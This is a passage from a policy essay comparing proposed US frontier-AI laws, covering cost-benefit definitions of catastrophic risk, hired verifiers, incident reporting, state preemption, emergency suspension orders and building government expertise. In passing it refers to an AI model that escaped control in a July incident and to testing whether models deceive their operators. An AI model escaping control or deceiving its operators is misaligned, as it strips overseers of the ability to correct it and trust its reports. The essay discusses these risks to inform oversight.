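On November 19 Trahan released a revised version that would set up an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. The same day three other representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. They were still asking experts for comments, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. A discussion draft followed in early December, as did Senator Adam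 Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe all three bills as creating a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None of the three has become law, and any that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January will lapse.

Two other proposals have less legal detail. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an independent agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

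### Who estimates the probabilities

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is unusual in making a cost-benefit test part of its central definition. Under that definition, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level if a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, considering the probability and size of both. Arguing that a model passes or fails this test would therefore require weighing its benefits against its risks, rather than describing only the benefits or only the worst case.

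The test has a flaw that the EPA's arsenic analysis avoided. Suppose a model brings $50 billion a year in benefits and has a 1% yearly chance of contributing to a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. A safeguard that cost $100 million a year and halved the chance of disaster would save an expected $5 billion a year, but the test would not require it because the model already passes. Regulators using a test like the EPA's would check whether each further safeguard is worth its cost, so they would not accept a large risk that could be cheaply reduced just because the model is very useful.

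The bill's definition of catastrophic risk could also exclude unlikely disasters. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property, if the model helped someone make a weapon, committed certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. But the risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the bill defines neither word. If each life is valued at $10 million, a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing everyone in the United States is an expected loss of $34 billion a year. An official who dismissed that risk as immaterial would repeat the mistake of rounding small risks down to zero.

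Developers would make the first estimates, because each would choose the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. An independent verification organisation would then judge whether the very largest developers' safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this to writing detailed technical standards into law, because verifiers can change their methods as the technology changes. That is an advantage when models improve within months.

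Each developer would hire its own verifier, which gives verifiers a commercial reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this with rules on conflicts of interest, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. Congress's auditors would also report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. But the threat of losing a licence works best against frequent failures. A lenient verifier that approves a model with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster will probably keep its licence for decades.

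Senator Maria Cantwell's principles, released in October, would rely more on government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, would write the safety standards, and government and outside testers would continuously test models against them. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide suggests that national security specialists could test whether a model helps design biological weapons, while outside groups test whether it deceives its operators. Under this division, people who know each hazard would estimate its risk. The government would also have its own figures to compare with those from a company's chosen verifier.

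### Whether anyone reviews inaction

The July bill would make neglect harder in some ways. Large developers would report on the dangers of models they use internally, normally every three months, so officials would hear about some risks before any public release. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to review every incident report from a developer. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But the summary mentions no duty to explain a decision not to act on such a referral. A short written explanation would take little effort and give Congress something to examine.

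The bill's thresholds could also lead regulators to neglect dangerous models. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would review the amounts of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law, but could only raise them, not lower them. That protects small companies from officials who want more power, but it becomes a problem if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. A California bill vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

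State laws are another safeguard against federal inaction. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on AI developers to address catastrophic risk. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called its predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping limits on state law would make it do more harm than good. In September, Senate negotiators were also planning to override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By December, none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws.

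The change favours people who fear neglect, because a state can act if the federal regulator does nothing. People who fear overreaction have a reasonable complaint, since a company would have to follow the strictest state's rules even if that state had acted in a panic. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the July bill's Republican sponsors wanted a single national standard to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Congress could compromise by letting states add duties unless the federal regulator had examined the same danger and published its reasons for not acting.

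### Whether the reasons are public

The White House framework does worst here. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI, though many of its details remain confidential. There is good reason to keep some test results secret, because a detailed account of how a model helps make a weapon could help someone make one. But this does not justify hiding who runs the tests, what would count as failing, or what happens to a model that fails. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are overreacting to a harmless model or approving a dangerous one.

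Under the July bill, developers would publish their safety frameworks, a report on each new model and an edited copy of each yearly audit. They could remove trade secrets and security details but would have to justify each removal and give the government the full text.

Incident reports would stay confidential. From 2028 the Under Secretary would give Congress and the president a yearly report with only combined, anonymous information. This seems inconsistent with Houchin's statement that the July escape was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Confidentiality may encourage companies to report promptly, and a yearly total is less likely to start an availability cascade than a single frightening story. But a total of, say, 40 incidents means little unless readers know how many models were in use and how serious the incidents were. Publishing incident rates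 by type and severity would help calm exaggerated fears and would also reveal growing dangers.

### Whether the body can resist pressure

None of the proposed designs is well protected from the president. Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint and supervise the Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates this position in a single line among its definitions, although the official would have to write several sets of rules within 180 days. Trahan's November revision partly addresses this by providing for an office, but the president would still control an office inside a department.

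Khanna's agency would formally be more independent, but since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss the members of such a commission at will. The nuclear regulator's record is also mixed, because its commissioners rejected the filtered vents that its career staff had recommended. The main advantage of Khanna's model may be a large, permanent expert staff, which would make the government less dependent on the companies' estimates, whoever led the agency.

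Pressure from industry is an equal concern. Amodei's plan would give the government stronger powers over his own company as well as its rivals, which counts in its favour. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Rules that a leading company can easily afford to follow may keep out smaller competitors.

Safety advocates had the opposite complaint about an earlier draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Both complaints are reasons to judge a company's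 proposal by its legal text, because an outline can describe strong powers without settling the conditions for using them.

### Whether it can act quickly and reverse itself

The emergency power in the July bill comes closest to satisfying both sides. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them or the danger passed. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

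The time limits reduce the cost of a mistake. Suppose suspending a model for 90 days costs $5 billion and the feared disaster would cost $1 trillion. The order is worth issuing if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least 0.5 percentage points. If officials are wrong, the suspension wastes $5 billion, while a permanent ban would waste $20 billion a year at the same rate. The shorter first order also gives officials 45 days to gather evidence that was unavailable at the start.

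The main weakness is the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which fits a model already attacking computer networks. The definition fits less well if the danger builds over several generations of models, each only slightly riskier than the last. According to the summary, the emergency power would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised orders, but it could leave the government without a remedy if a court read the conditions narrowly.

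For slower dangers, the July bill relies on ordinary rulemaking, which provides the advance review that people who fear overreaction want but delays action by months or years. Under the MONITOR Act, by contrast, a model would stay off the market until the regulator approved it, so delay would prevent releases instead of allowing them. A cautious or understaffed office could hold back a useful model by failing to decide. A deadline for each decision would reduce that problem, although an office with too few specialists might then approve models it had not properly examined.

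Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would not require estimating the odds in each case. It would allow time to test a new model before it could speed up the development of its successor. The losses from the delay are fairly predictable, but the wait would apply equally to safe and dangerous models, and testers would need to be ready to use the time.

### Building expertise before imposing limits

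All these arrangements depend on officials who understand frontier AI, and governments have few of them. The legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build this expertise now and avoid heavy restrictions until the need for them is clear. They think there is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what future AI systems will be able to do, but a technology with major military uses will need some government oversight. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years, so a government that waits for proof of danger before starting will be unprepared when the proof arrives.

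Their programme includes reporting and transparency rules, outside audits, government testing and legal protection for employees who disclose serious dangers. They also want laws that let regulators update definitions, and rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model showing a particular dangerous ability. They consider the burden on companies small. By their account, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months.

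This approach should appeal to people who fear overreaction, because a government that knows little about AI is more likely to regulate badly in a crisis. Without years of test results to help them identify the one dangerous kind of model, officials might restrict all models after an accident.

Winter and Bullock go too far when they claim that governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on preparation because so much is at stake that even a 5% chance of some improvement would justify the cost. As with air marshals, a large enough assumed loss can justify any expense, even a useless one. They could argue for preparation without this reasoning. An office that costs $200 million a year and guards against a $1 trillion disaster breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.02 percentage points. That is a modest requirement, but officials should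 still ask which kinds of preparation are most likely to meet it.

People who want no new rules argue that governments usually regulate new technologies badly. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, favours "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. Supporters point to nuclear power, where heavy regulation may have led to many deaths from air pollution by keeping coal plants open. Winter and Bullock find much of this persuasive but reply that nobody would leave the private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market. A supporter of Thierer could answer that a new agency will look for reasons to use its powers. Winter and Bullock observe that regulatory systems are hard to change once they exist, so powers that expire are safer than permanent ones.

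Supporters of immediate regulation object that companies still decide for themselves which models are dangerous. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for the government to set hazard levels for AI within six months, similar to those for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level would require its own safeguards, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. On this view, detecting a dangerous model does little good if the government has no power to stop it.

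Winter and Bullock reply that strict early rules may do more harm than the dangers they address. Restrictions in democracies might not reduce the overall risk if research continued in authoritarian countries, and capable AI might prevent other catastrophes, such as a pandemic. When nobody can tell whether the benefits outweigh the risks, Winter and Bullock prefer to rely on the record of new technologies, which have usually benefited society. That record is weak evidence about the worst cases, because nobody would have survived to record them.

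They also argued in April that much stricter measures, such as a treaty banning frontier AI development, had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That may still be true of a ban, but serious proposals have since widened to include licensing. Their position leaves room for licensing, since they accept that firm rules could become necessary if grave dangers appeared, but they do not specify how much evidence would be enough. A government that followed their advice would need to state in advance which test results or incidents would trigger restrictions.
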